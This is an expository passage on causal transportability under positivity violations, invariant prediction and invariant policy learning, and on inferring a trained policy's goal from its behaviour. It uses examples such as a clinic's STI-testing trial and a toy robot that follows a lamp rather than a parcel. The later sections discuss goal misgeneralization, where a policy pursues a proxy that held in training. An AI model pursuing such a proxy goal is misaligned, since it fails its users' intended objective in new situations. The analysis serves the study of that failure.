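In the example, though, X₁ and X₂ both copy their hidden cause, so they are always equal. When both are 0, the two outcomes match with probability 5/9, and when both are 1, they match with probability 4/9. Kivva and colleagues construct two models that fit these data perfectly. In one, the probability of a match depends only on X₂, and in the other it depends only on X₁. If somebody sets X₁ to 0 and X₂ to 1, the outcomes match with probability 4/9 in the first model and 5/9 in the second. The formula doesn't determine which model is right, because both of its factors are undefined when X₁ and X₂ differ. Similarly, training records can't show whether the robot follows the lamp or the parcel.

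Without positivity, then, do-calculus can yield a formula for a quantity that the data don't determine. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, prove a more general result for observational data. If a treatment has a causal path to the outcome, and nothing guarantees that every value of the treatment occurs, the diagram and the data don't determine the treatment's effect. They also point out that positivity can conflict with what else is known about the system. If one variable is a fixed function of another, some combinations of their values must have probability zero. In training, the lamp's position is such a function of the parcel's position.

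Many theorems about transportability therefore assume positivity. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) assumes that every combination of values has a positive probability. In medicine, researchers can check the assumption before they estimate anything. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, includes this check in an assessment of whether an analysis is feasible.

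For a trained policy, whether positivity holds depends on how one describes a situation. A network that receives images will almost never see the same pixels twice, so positivity fails at the level of pixels for every policy, including those that work well. The CoinRun agents crossed levels they had never seen because the layouts had varied in training. Someone who lists too few features can miss a gap, for example by checking the lamp and the parcel separately and overlooking their agreement. But listing more features makes gaps more likely, since 20 features with two values each give about a million combinations. According to *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026), even a moderate number of features makes violations likely when the experiment is small.

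Only the variables in the formula have to satisfy positivity, so a constant is harmless if neither the policy's choice nor the reward depends on it. But training records can't show that a policy ignores the floor, because the floor never changed.

### A trial without women and a clinic that is 57% women

Researchers in medicine often have to decide what to do when positivity fails. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues compared the options in *Transportability without positivity* (2024), using a case where they could look up the right answer. In their example, a clinic wants more of its patients to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. It can text them either a link for ordering a self-sampling kit or directions to walk-in testing. It can't run its own trial, but it has data from a trial at another site.

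The data came from a trial by Wilson, Free and colleagues (2017), reported in *Internet-accessed sexually transmitted infection (e-STI) testing and results service*. They sent one of the two messages to each of 2,063 people aged 16 to 30 in two London boroughs. Within six weeks, 50.0% of those sent the link for kits had taken a test, compared with 26.6% of those sent the list of clinics.

Zivich and colleagues left out participants with missing outcomes and then removed all the women, which left 1,016 people. Of these, 53% took a test after receiving the link for kits and 21% after receiving the list of clinics, a difference of 32 percentage points. They also simulated a clinic with 1,000 patients, 57% of them women. Sex was now a constant in the source that varied in the target. (Wilson and colleagues counted only 846 men, so the later paper may have swapped the labels for the two sexes.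 The reasoning is the same either way.)

If we ignore age, the coefficients that Zivich and colleagues estimated from the full trial imply an effect of about 16 points for women, and so about 23 points for the whole clinic, which is what the answer should have been.

One response is to narrow the target to the clinic's men. The resulting estimate is valid for only 43% of the patients, and it overstates the effect if applied to the whole clinic. The clinic still has to decide what to send to women. If it offers kits only to men because the evidence covers only men, it may create a gap in testing between the sexes. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes a milder version, in which researchers adjust the target on some features and leave the others unchanged.

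Researchers could instead drop sex from the analysis and adjust only for age. That would give them an estimate for the whole clinic, but they would have to assume that the messages affect men and women of the same age equally. In the simulation, this estimate was also too high. It was close to the estimate for men alone because men and women in the clinic had the same age distribution.

The remaining option is to bring in outside knowledge. Zivich and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the men and added two terms for women. One shifts how likely women are to take a test at all, and the other shifts the effect of the link for kits. The trial without women says nothing about the size of these shifts, so the researchers drew them 10,000 times from a distribution that represented outside knowledge and recalculated the effect each time. The results depended on that distribution:

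| Assumed difference between women and men | Estimated effect for the clinic |
|---|---|
| None, with certainty | Too high, as when dropping sex |
| Centred on none, but uncertain | Kits still better, with much less precision |
| Correct on average, with some uncertainty | Almost the same as in the full trial, with less precision |
| Wrong direction | Too high |

The success in the third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zivich and colleagues took the correct shifts from the full trial, which a real clinic would not have. It shows that the method gives the right answer when the outside knowledge is right. But they argue persuasively that applying the men's result to everyone also relies on outside knowledge. Doing so is equivalent to the first row of the table, where the researcher is certain that women respond as men do.

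Outside knowledge can introduce errors in a model's structure or in the numbers researchers put into it, a distinction Korf, Hunink and colleagues (2026) draw in *Decision-analytical models as causal models*. For example, a model of the clinic could include the right terms for women but take the sizes of those terms from a country where women use such services differently.

### Constants that more measurements can't reveal

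The clinic knew that its trial had no women, but *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) describes a constant that is easier to miss. A government programme in northern Uganda gave cash grants to young adults who wanted training or help in starting a business. In a randomized experiment, the grants increased vocational training by 337 hours. Weighting the participants to resemble the rest of northern Uganda in characteristics such as age, gender and education lowered the estimate to 207 hours.

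But everyone in the experiment had filled out an application and passed a screening. If motivation affects how much people benefit, the experiment has no data on less motivated people, and weighting can't supply it. Huang points out that measuring motivation would not help either, because all the participants would still be above a certain level of motivation. Similarly, recording more about each training room would not produce a room with the lamp over the wrong door.

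The size of the resulting error depends on the share of the target that the source leaves out, and on how different that part is:

error = share left out × (average in the covered part − average in the part left out)

For the clinic, this gives about 0.57 × (32 − 16) ≈ 9 points, the difference between the men's effect of 32 and the clinic's 23. For the lamp policy, it gives 0.4 × (1 − 0) = 0.4, the difference between the training score of 1.0 and the deployment score of 0.6. Designers may be able to estimate the share left out, but they can't learn the average for that share from the source.

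Knowing exactly how an effect varies within the source doesn't determine how it varies outside it. A follow-up paper, *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), considers HIV trials that admit only patients whose count of a certain immune cell is below a threshold. Even if researchers knew precisely how the treatment effect varied below the threshold, the effect could rise, fall or level off above the threshold without changing the trial data.

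### Bounds from the part that the source covers

Researchers who don't want to assume anything about women can still use the data on men. Men make up about 43% of the clinic, and the link for kits raises the share of men who take a test by 32 points. If we ignore age, men add 0.43 × 32 ≈ 14 points to the effect for the whole clinic. At one extreme, every woman would take a test with the link and none would without it; at the other, the reverse. Women therefore add between −57 and +57 points, and the effect for the clinic lies between −44 and +71 points, allowing for rounding.

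The true value of about 23 is well inside this range, but the range is too wide to determine which message is better. If we assume the link for kits is at least as effective for women as the list of clinics, the lower limit rises to 14 points, which is enough to choose the link.

Partial transportability, which Park and Lee used to rule out actions, generalizes this reasoning. Jalaldoust and colleagues call a target quantity partially transportable if the source data and the selection diagram determine an upper limit for it. That limit is the highest value the quantity takes in any set of source and target models that fits both the data and the diagram.

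There are infinitely many such models, but if the variables have finitely many values, we only need to consider each possible response. If Y and its cause X can each be 0 or 1, Y can respond in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. A model then only has to specify how common each response is, including how it is associated with the hidden causes of X. If the selection diagram has no selection node for Y, these proportions must be the same in the source and the target. A computer can then search for the worst case. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting limit is tight, meaning that no lower limit would be valid for all the models.

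For larger problems, the models are neural networks. In one test, classifiers had to decide whether a red or green handwritten digit was at least five. The colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training set and 80% in the other, but the mechanism that set the colour could differ in the target. A classifier trained in the ordinary way could do well in training by relying on colour, but its worst-case error rate on target images was about 95%. For a classifier trained on grey images, the worst-case error rate was 25%.

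In this test, some images in both training sets had the less common colour. If the colour had always matched the label, positivity would have failed and the theorems would not have applied. The same idea still works in the two-door room, which is small enough to search by hand.

Suppose that only the agreement between lamp and parcel changes at deployment, while the floor stays grey. There are then four situations, and training determines the policy's choice in the two where the lamp is right. Four deterministic policies remain:

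| Parcel left, lamp right | Parcel right, lamp left | Description | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens left | Opens right | Parcel policy | 1.0 |
| Opens left | Opens left | Goes left if lamp and parcel disagree | 0.8 |
| Opens right | Opens right | Goes right if lamp and parcel disagree | 0.8 |
| Opens right | Opens left | Lamp policy | 0.6 |

(The two scores of 0.8 assume that the lamp is wrong equally often for each position of the parcel.) Policies that choose at random fall in between. If the engineers know only the training results and how often the lamp will be wrong, they can conclude that the reward will be between 0.6 and 1.0. The lamp policy earns 0.6 and the parcel policy earns 1.0, so no further analysis of the same information could narrow the range.

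If the floor also changes, training covers only 42% of the rooms at deployment, and the range of possible scores widens to 0.42–1.0. A policy gets the lowest score if it opens the wrong door whenever the lamp is wrong or the floor isn't grey. Such a policy may seem unlikely, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how networks learn.

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains that, in a case with two sources, every value within a tight range is correct for some model that fits the available information. More data from the same sources would not narrow the range, but data from the target would, and enough of it would reduce the range to a single value.

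### Limiting extrapolation

Researchers often don't want to report a range as wide as the clinic's, so they extend a pattern from the source instead. Suppose a treatment helps 60% of patients aged 40 and 50% of those aged 50. A straight line through these points predicts 40% at age 60. This is the same as giving the older group a weight of 2 and the younger group a weight of −1, since 2 × 50 − 1 × 60 = 40. An average with only positive weights would stay between 50% and 60%, so the negative weight shows that the estimate goes beyond the data.

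Many methods either forbid negative weights or allow them without limit. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (Arbour, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes them and lets the researcher vary the penalty. With no penalty, the prediction at age 60 is 40%. With a very large penalty, the best available choice is to put all the weight on the patients aged 50, which gives 50%. Arbour and colleagues recommend reporting how the estimate changes as the penalty increases, because a large change means the result depends on the assumed pattern.

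Arbour and colleagues applied the method to a trial that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction in 1,271 people. They wanted to compare the drugs' effects on relapse among Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines, but the trial included few of them. As the penalty increased, the estimated difference between the drugs moved towards zero. In some versions it changed sign, so that the other drug appeared to do better. They advise caution about any estimate for this group and say that researchers need more representative trial data.

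This approach helps when the source has little data for part of the target, but it can't help with a feature that never varied. Agreement between lamp and parcel was 1 in every training room. If the weights sum to 1, any weighted average of these values is also 1, even if some weights are negative, so no weighting can represent a room where lamp and parcel disagree.

An assumption about the policy's form could fill the gap, but that assumption needs evidence from elsewhere, just as Brown and Young's method needed mazes that separated colour from shape.

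### What is missing, the policy's response or the world's

In both the clinic and the robot examples, the source lacks part of what the target contains, but the missing information is in different places. Everyone at the clinic can read the text message without knowing how women will respond to it. In the two-door room, the engineers don't know what the policy will do in a new situation, but they have the policy and can run it.

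If the designers wrote the reward rule, "1 for opening the parcel's door and 0 otherwise", they know that it does not involve the lamp or the floor. The only unknown is then how the policy responds to new situations. If the floor stays grey, the engineers can set up one room with the parcel on the left and the lamp on the right, and another with the two reversed. Testing a deterministic policy in these two rooms is enough to replace the range of 0.6 to 1.0 with an exact score. If the floor may change too, they need six rooms, one for each situation that never occurred in training. A policy that sometimes chooses at random needs repeated runs.

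A drug or a text message can't be tested this way. Even with a complete description of a drug, a pharmacist needs patients to test it. Running a network takes little effort by comparison, but real systems have far more than eight situations, so engineers have to choose which to test.

Testing the policy is not enough if the world's response may also depend on the constant. Suppose the reward comes from the building's residents, who in training were pleased whenever the robot opened the door with both the parcel and the lamp. The engineers do not know what the residents want when the lamp hangs over the other door. They may still want the door with the parcel opened, or they may use the lamp to mark the door they want opened, in which case the lamp policy scores 1.0 and the parcel policy 0.6. Even if the engineers know which door each policy opens, the reward for either policy could be anywhere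 from 0.6 to 1.0.

Running the policy in a copy of the room helps here only if the copy includes the residents' reactions. If the engineers program those reactions, the test only repeats their assumptions. They need outside knowledge, such as what residents say they want, or new data from rooms where the lamp is wrong. A small trial in the real building would provide both.

Many systems have both problems. Before the pandemic, developers could have tested the policy's response by giving Alice's assistant a made-up message about a lockdown, and found that it still booked a restaurant. But they could not have learned from the assistant whether Alice would prefer a video call, a walk in the park or no meeting at all. Users' reactions also affect which situations come next. If Alice stops answering the assistant after a bad booking, that situation may also be new to it, and its developers can't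 predict from the policy alone how often this will happen.

Both remedies also require someone to have noticed the constant. If the engineers believe the lamp will always hang over the parcel's door, they draw no selection node for the lamp and conclude the policy will score exactly 1.0 in rooms with grey floors. The calculation would be correct for their diagram, and nothing in the training data would contradict it.

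## What invariant prediction can and cannot detect

Researchers using invariant prediction compare data from several environments and look for features whose relation to an outcome is the same in all of them. They don't need a selection diagram, so they don't have to say in advance which mechanisms may differ. If a robot's training rooms came from several buildings, engineers could use the method to find unstable relations they hadn't thought of.

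### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proposed the original method, invariant causal prediction. The method requires records of an outcome and some features, grouped by environment. An environment can be a hospital, a period of time or an experiment, and the researchers don't need to know how the environments differ.

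A set of features is invariant if the outcome, given the values of those features, has the same distribution in every observed environment. The direct causes of the outcome form such a set, provided that the mechanism producing the outcome is the same everywhere and no hidden factor affects both the causes and the outcome. Other sets may be invariant too. The method has three steps:

1. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the set is invariant.
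2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return only the features that belong to all of these sets.

Researchers can test a set of predictors by fitting one regression model to the data from all environments and checking whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each. In an example from Peters and colleagues, the activity of one gene varied more in experiments that disabled single genes than in ordinary observations, so the empty set was not invariant. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene. The method therefore returns either the second gene or nothing, depending on which other sets pass.

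If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every returned feature is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes is itself invariant, so it passes at least 95% of the time, and when it does, no other feature can belong to every set that passes.

Bühlmann points out in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) that this guarantee holds even if the environments don't really differ. However, it doesn't cover power, the probability of finding the causes that exist. With only one environment, even the empty set is invariant, so the method returns no causes. Adding environments can reveal more causes, but only if the environments differ in useful ways.

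### Why a constant never appears in the output

Suppose a feature C had the value c in every environment, and S is an invariant set that contains C. Let T be the same set without C. Because C always equals c, knowing its value adds no information, so in every environment e

P_e(y | t) = P_e(y | t, C = c)

The right-hand side is the same in all environments because S is invariant, so the left-hand side is too, which makes T invariant. For every invariant set that contains the constant, there is therefore another that doesn't, so the constant can't belong to all of them. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) notes that if no set is invariant, the output is empty by convention. The method therefore never returns C.

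Adding C to an invariant set also leaves it invariant, by the same equation. The output omits a constant whether the outcome depends on it completely or not at all, so its absence doesn't show that the constant is harmless.

The argument also applies to two features that always match. If the lamp is over the parcel's door in every environment, we can replace the lamp with the parcel in any invariant set that contains the lamp. The new set carries the same information, so it is also invariant. We can also replace the parcel with the lamp, so the method returns neither feature, even though the parcel determines which door is correct.

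Much of the theory excludes constants. Bühlmann assumes that the features have a positive definite covariance matrix, which rules out any feature with zero variance. In a regression, the effect of a constant can't be separated from the intercept, the baseline value that the model adds to every prediction.

Peters and colleagues show that researchers can also create environments by splitting a single dataset, as long as they split it by something the outcome doesn't affect. Engineers could divide the training rooms by date, for example, but every group would still have a grey floor and a lamp over the parcel's door.

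### The two-door room in several buildings

Let the outcome be the correct door, and let the features be the parcel's position, the lamp's position and the floor's colour. In building A the parcel is on the right in 50% of rooms, and in building B in 80%. In both, the lamp is always over the parcel's door and the floor is always grey. Building C is like A, except that the lamp is wrong in 10% of rooms. Including the floor in a set makes no difference, so four rows cover all eight sets:

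| Features in the set, with or without the floor | Buildings A and B | Buildings A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not invariant | Not invariant |
| Parcel | Invariant | Invariant |
| Lamp | Invariant | Not invariant |
| Parcel and lamp | Invariant | Invariant |
| **Features in every invariant set** | **None** | **Parcel** |

The empty set is not invariant because the right-hand door is correct more often in B than in A. With only these two buildings, the parcel alone and the lamp alone are each invariant. They have no feature in common, so the output is empty. In C, the door under the lamp is correct only 90% of the time, which rules out the lamp and leaves the parcel. A small sample could miss this, since the door under the lamp would be correct in all of 30 rooms from C with probability 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

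Buildings A and B would be enough to reject the lamp even if it were equally reliable in both. Suppose it were wrong in 10% of rooms in each building. When the lamp is on the right, the parcel would also be on the right with probability 0.9 in A, but with probability 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.97 in B, where parcels are usually on the right anyway.

Invariant prediction cannot determine whether the correct door depends on the colour of the floor, because the parcel alone is an invariant set, and so are the parcel and the floor together. More buildings with grey floors would not show whether the correct door changes when the floor is blue.

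So far the outcome has been the correct door, which the engineers already know if they wrote the reward rule. To learn about the policy, they can instead use the door the robot opens as the outcome. The method's main assumption is then easy to satisfy, because the same network runs in every building. With all three buildings, the method returns the lamp for the lamp policy and the parcel for the parcel policy. It also returns the parcel for the floor policy, which behaves exactly like the parcel policy on grey floors.

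Mogensen and colleagues propose a variant that finds more causes. It returns every feature that belongs to at least one minimal invariant set, which is a set that stops being invariant if any feature is removed. Under their assumptions, every returned feature is a direct or indirect cause. A constant can't belong to a minimal set, since removing it changes nothing. With buildings A and B, however, the parcel alone and the lamp alone are both minimal sets, so the variant returns both and wrongly lists the lamp as a cause of the correct door. The guarantee fails because it assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the causal diagram implies it. If the lamp always matches the parcel, knowing the parcel's position doesn't help predict the correct door once we know the lamp's position, even though the parcel's position is the cause.

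### Invariant risk minimization

With d features there are 2ᵈ sets to test, so the search soon becomes impractical. A robot that receives pixels has no ready-made list of features at all. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) therefore replaces the search with a training objective. The model has two parts. The first, Φ, turns the input into features, and the second, β, turns those features into a prediction. Training minimizes the average loss over the environments,

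(1/n) Σ_e R_e(Φ, β),

where n is the number of environments and R_e is the loss in environment e. There is one constraint, which is that β must be the best possible predictor for the features Φ in every environment. If Φ includes an unstable feature, the best way to use that feature will usually differ between environments, so no single β will satisfy the constraint.

Enforcing this exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss in each environment:

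R_e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖²

The gradient ∇_β R_e measures how quickly the loss changes with β. For the usual losses, it is zero when β is the best choice. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The constraint doesn't rule out a feature that was reliable in every training environment. In buildings A and B, a model that predicts the correct door from the lamp makes no mistakes, so it satisfies the constraint just as well as a model that uses the parcel.

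The number of environments the method needs depends on the problem. The guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* for linear models requires a number that grows in proportion to the number of parameters in Φ, although two were often enough in the paper's experiments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharper threshold for a model in which some features always relate to the label in the same way and others, the environmental features, do not. If everything is linear and each environment provides unlimited data, the method ignores the environmental features when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise it relies on them, and a predictor that uses only environmental features can achieve a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor.

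With 1,000 environmental features, training would need at least 1,001 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than training environments.

For nonlinear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized objective and closely matches the best invariant predictor on the training data. In sufficiently different environments, this predictor behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained model. If the correlation between the environmental features and the label reverses, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but not how often training finds them.

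Adding environments doesn't fix every failure. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies an example with two binary features, where invariant predictors must ignore the second. Two environments are enough to establish this, but a practical version of invariant risk minimization still fails because its test for invariance differs from the intended definition.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the search for invariant features can be computationally hard. They consider two environments with linear relations and assume that the researcher knows all the relevant averages exactly. Even then, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments, so no efficient algorithm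 can do this in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem stays hard even when the data contain enough information to identify the right features.

This is a worst-case result about choosing features from a given list, so it doesn't directly cover a network that constructs its own. Short lists are still manageable, since 12 features give only 4,096 sets. For longer lists, Gu and colleagues propose an ordinary regression that penalizes a feature more if predictions that use it vary more between environments. This method finds the causal solution efficiently if the features have a suitably simple structure.

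*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every set of features by estimating each feature's effect in each environment and checking whether the effects are similar and clearly different from zero. Researchers can also supply prior knowledge. Any conclusion about a feature that never varied would have to come entirely from that knowledge, as it did for the women missing from the clinic's trial.

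### Stable features that are not causes

A feature can be reliable in a new environment without being a cause of the outcome. Jalaldoust and colleagues show this with a binary outcome that depends on whether an odd number of ten binary features equal 1, though a hidden factor reverses the outcome in 20% of cases. Another feature, W, records the hidden factor almost perfectly in two source environments but is useless in the target environment. A further feature, Z, is an effect of the outcome, and in every environment it copies the outcome 90% of the time and W otherwise.

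They report these error rates for three classifiers:

| Features used | First source | Second source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

(The noise levels in the example imply slightly different figures, including 2% instead of 4% for the first classifier and 4.5–5% for the third.)

The first classifier does best in the source environments and worst in the target. The second uses only causes, and its error rate never changes, but in the target it is wrong five times as often as the third, which uses no causes. Z predicts the outcome well because the mechanism that produces Z from the outcome stays the same.

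The lamp in the two-door room resembles Z in that it is an effect of the parcel's position. If the person hanging the lamp also always put it over the parcel's door at deployment, the lamp policy would score 1.0. To predict a failure, engineers therefore need to know both whether the policy follows a proxy and whether the link between that proxy and the intended feature will change.

An unstable feature can also be useful. Gu and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. In one environment, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, while in another both figures are 70%. An invariant classifier ignores the background because its reliability varies between environments. This helps where cows stand on sand, but it may reduce accuracy wherever the background indicates the correct animal more than half the time.

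### Policies that use only invariant features

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea from predictions to decisions. A policy observes some features and chooses an action, and the reward depends on the action, the features and possibly some hidden factors. Environments may differ in the features and the hidden factors, but not in the mechanism that determines the reward.

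In the main example, action 0 earns a higher reward when a hidden factor is high, and action 1 does when it is low. One observed feature rises with the hidden factor in training, so a policy learns to choose action 0 when this feature is high. In a new environment, the feature falls as the hidden factor rises, so the same rule tends to choose the worse action. A second observed feature affects the reward directly and is unrelated to the hidden factor, so a policy can rely on it in both environments.

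For each set of features, the method tests whether the reward, given those features, has the same distribution in every environment under a policy that uses only that set. Because the recorded data may come from a policy that used other features, the method first resamples the records to imitate data from a policy that didn't. Among the sets that pass, it chooses the one whose best policy yields the most reward.

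The resulting policy is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least as much in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action. Under stronger assumptions, it also has the highest worst-case reward of all policies. One of these assumptions is that for every environment there is another with the same distribution of observed features in which the unstable features carry no information about the hidden factors.

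Both guarantees require every possible combination of feature values to have support in every environment, so they don't cover a training constant that varies at deployment. The method also assumes that a set invariant in the observed environments will be invariant in unseen ones. The lamp passes the invariance test in buildings A and B but would fail it at deployment. The parcel and the lamp would also tie for the highest reward in A and B, so the method could choose either.

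Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if no hidden factors affect the reward, ordinary training on the combined data is optimal and invariance adds nothing. The two-door robot sees everything that determines its reward, so this result would apply if the training rooms had included every combination of parcel, lamp and floor.

In Saengkyongam and colleagues' simulations of their main example, the invariant policy's worst loss in new environments stayed limited, while the loss of a policy that used both features grew as the environments became less like the training ones. Their results on medical data were less clear. They used records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies from person to person. They grouped 21 research sites into four environments as a rough substitute for continents, trained policies on three and tested them on the fourth. The invariant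 policy did about as well as the ordinary ones.

The researchers then removed two genetic factors from the data and added an artificial feature whose relation to those factors differed between environments. The invariant policy did better in most of the test environments. But in one, the method failed to exclude the artificial feature, possibly because the feature did not vary enough across the other three. The warfarin study therefore supports the method mainly where the researchers created the instability themselves.

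### When only the effect of an action is invariant

The environment often influences the reward directly. Suppose the residents of one building give the robot an extra point for every room. It earns 2 there for opening the parcel's door and 1 for opening the other, instead of 1 and 0. The reward for a given parcel position now differs between buildings, so the parcel is no longer an invariant set. But the parcel's door is still worth one point more than the other, which is all the robot needs to know to choose correctly.

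Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, call a set of features effect-invariant if the difference in average reward between any two actions, given those features, is the same in every environment. This is equivalent to writing the average reward as a sum of two parts:

average reward = ψ(features, action) + ν(features, environment)

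The second part may change in any way between environments, but it doesn't depend on the action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

The guarantees for effect-invariant sets are similar to the earlier ones. In a new environment, the best policy based on an effect-invariant set does at least as well as always taking the same action. It also has the best worst-case performance if policies that use other features have no advantage in at least one possible environment. The method again requires full support, and effect-invariance in training must carry over to the new environment.

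Saengkyongam and colleagues tested this on data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that suggested short walks up to five times a day. They treated each of 27 users as an environment and measured how many steps the user took in the 30 minutes after each decision to send or withhold a suggestion. No set of features was fully invariant across users, but five sets passed the test for effect-invariance. None of the five included how often the user used the app.

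Each policy was trained on all users but one and tested on the user left out. For 17 of the 27 users, the effect-invariant policy did better than a policy that used all the features (p = 0.008), although the average improvement was small. The trial had already ended, so no user received suggestions from the new policy. Instead, a model fitted to each user's data simulated that user's response.

### Passing the test by ignoring too much

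Engineers can also test a finished policy for invariance by changing a feature and checking that the policy's behaviour stays the same. But a policy passes this test for any feature it fails to track, as the lamp policy does for the parcel. For example, a robot that always opens the left door is invariant to everything in the room, but it finds the parcel only half the time.

Comparing rewards across environments detects the lamp policy if the lamp's reliability varies. For a given lamp position, the policy's average reward is 1 in buildings A and B but 0.9 in C. The robot that always opens the left door still passes. In every building, it earns 1 when the parcel is on the left and 0 when the parcel is on the right, so its reward given the parcel's position is invariant. Because a policy can pass by being equally bad in every building, Saengkyongam and colleagues choose the policy with the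 highest reward from those that pass.

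## Inferring a policy's goal from its behaviour in training

Transport formulas and invariance tests concern distributions of outcomes, such as how often a policy opens the correct door. A claim about the policy's goal needs further premises. Suppose the robot opens the door under the lamp although the parcel is behind the other one. The same behaviour could occur because the robot is pursuing the lamp, because it is pursuing the reward but relying on a false model of the room in which the lamp determines which door earns it, or because it is following a fixed rule and pursuing nothing.

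### The premise that the policy maximizes something

To attribute a goal at all, we have to assume that the policy acts as if it were maximizing some objective. Langosco and colleagues turn this assumption into a calculation when they compare the agent and device explanations of a policy's behaviour. Let τ be a record of what the policy did in the new environment. The agent explanation averages over possible reward functions R, and the device explanation averages over fixed rules d:

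p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. A common choice makes p(τ | R) proportional to e^R(τ), so records with more reward are more probable. The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward function.

One test used a small grid world where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy kept walking to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and the calculated probability of the agent explanation was above 0.999. Another policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. For that policy, the probability was about 0.07.

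The answer depends on which reward functions we allow. Suppose the floor stays grey and the robot follows the lamp in all four possible situations. There are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic rules, so if they are equally likely, this behaviour has probability 1/16 under the device explanation. If the only possible objectives are the parcel and the lamp, also equally likely, it has probability 1/2 under the agent explanation. But we could invent an objective for each of the 16 rules, such as "open the left door whenever lamp and parcel disagree". If these were also equally likely, the probability under the agent explanation would fall to 1/16 too. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

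Shah and colleagues define consistency with a goal without using a prior. They call a policy's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if the policy performs that task well there without further tuning. The lamp policy's behaviour is consistent with both the parcel goal and the lamp goal in training, but only with the lamp goal in rooms where the lamp is wrong. This definition is easier to apply, but it doesn't rank the goals that fit the behaviour.

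The two definitions can also classify the same failure differently. Suppose new doors hide the parcel from the robot's camera, and the robot goes to a misplaced lamp. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this would be goal misgeneralization, since the behaviour is goal-directed and the reward is low. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because no amount of tuning would help the robot find a parcel it can't see.

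Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the whole approach. They examine a related definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimizes that function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, as a reward does. If we take the cheese out of a mouse's maze, no route reaches cheese, so aimless wandering fits the goal of reaching cheese as well as any other behaviour does.

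The same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese it can eat now. It is generally hard to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one that has the same conditions and one more. If the extra condition was always true in training, training behaviour can't distinguish them at all. For example, if the floor was grey in every training room, a policy with the goal "open the parcel's door" would behave the same in training as one with the goal "open the parcel's door if the floor is grey".

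Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure. The calculation with 16 rules supports this conclusion, since its result changed with our list of objectives. But two observers with different lists can still agree on which door the robot will open next, so the objection weakens claims about a system's goal more than it weakens predictions of behaviour.

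### The premise that one objective fits best

Even if a policy is maximizing something, its behaviour may fit several objectives. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour, call this problem unidentifiability. Langosco and colleagues describe two kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished in 2016.

Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can rank all policies in the same way. A robot that earns 5 for the parcel's door and 3 for the other should behave exactly like one that earns 1 and 0. This doesn't matter if we only want to predict choices. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions fit everything we have observed but reward different behaviour in situations we haven't observed, as the parcel and lamp objectives do.

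Suppose an observer considers these two objectives equally likely and assumes that the robot opens its preferred door 95% of the time. After 1,000 training rooms, the probabilities are still 50% each, because both objectives predict the same door in every room. If the robot then opens the lamp's door in a single room where that door is the wrong one, the probability of the lamp objective rises to 95%.

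An observer who can design environments is therefore much better placed to infer a policy's goal than one who can only watch. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the conditions under which experiments in designed environments can in principle identify a goal. The agent must observe everything relevant, maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. They think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

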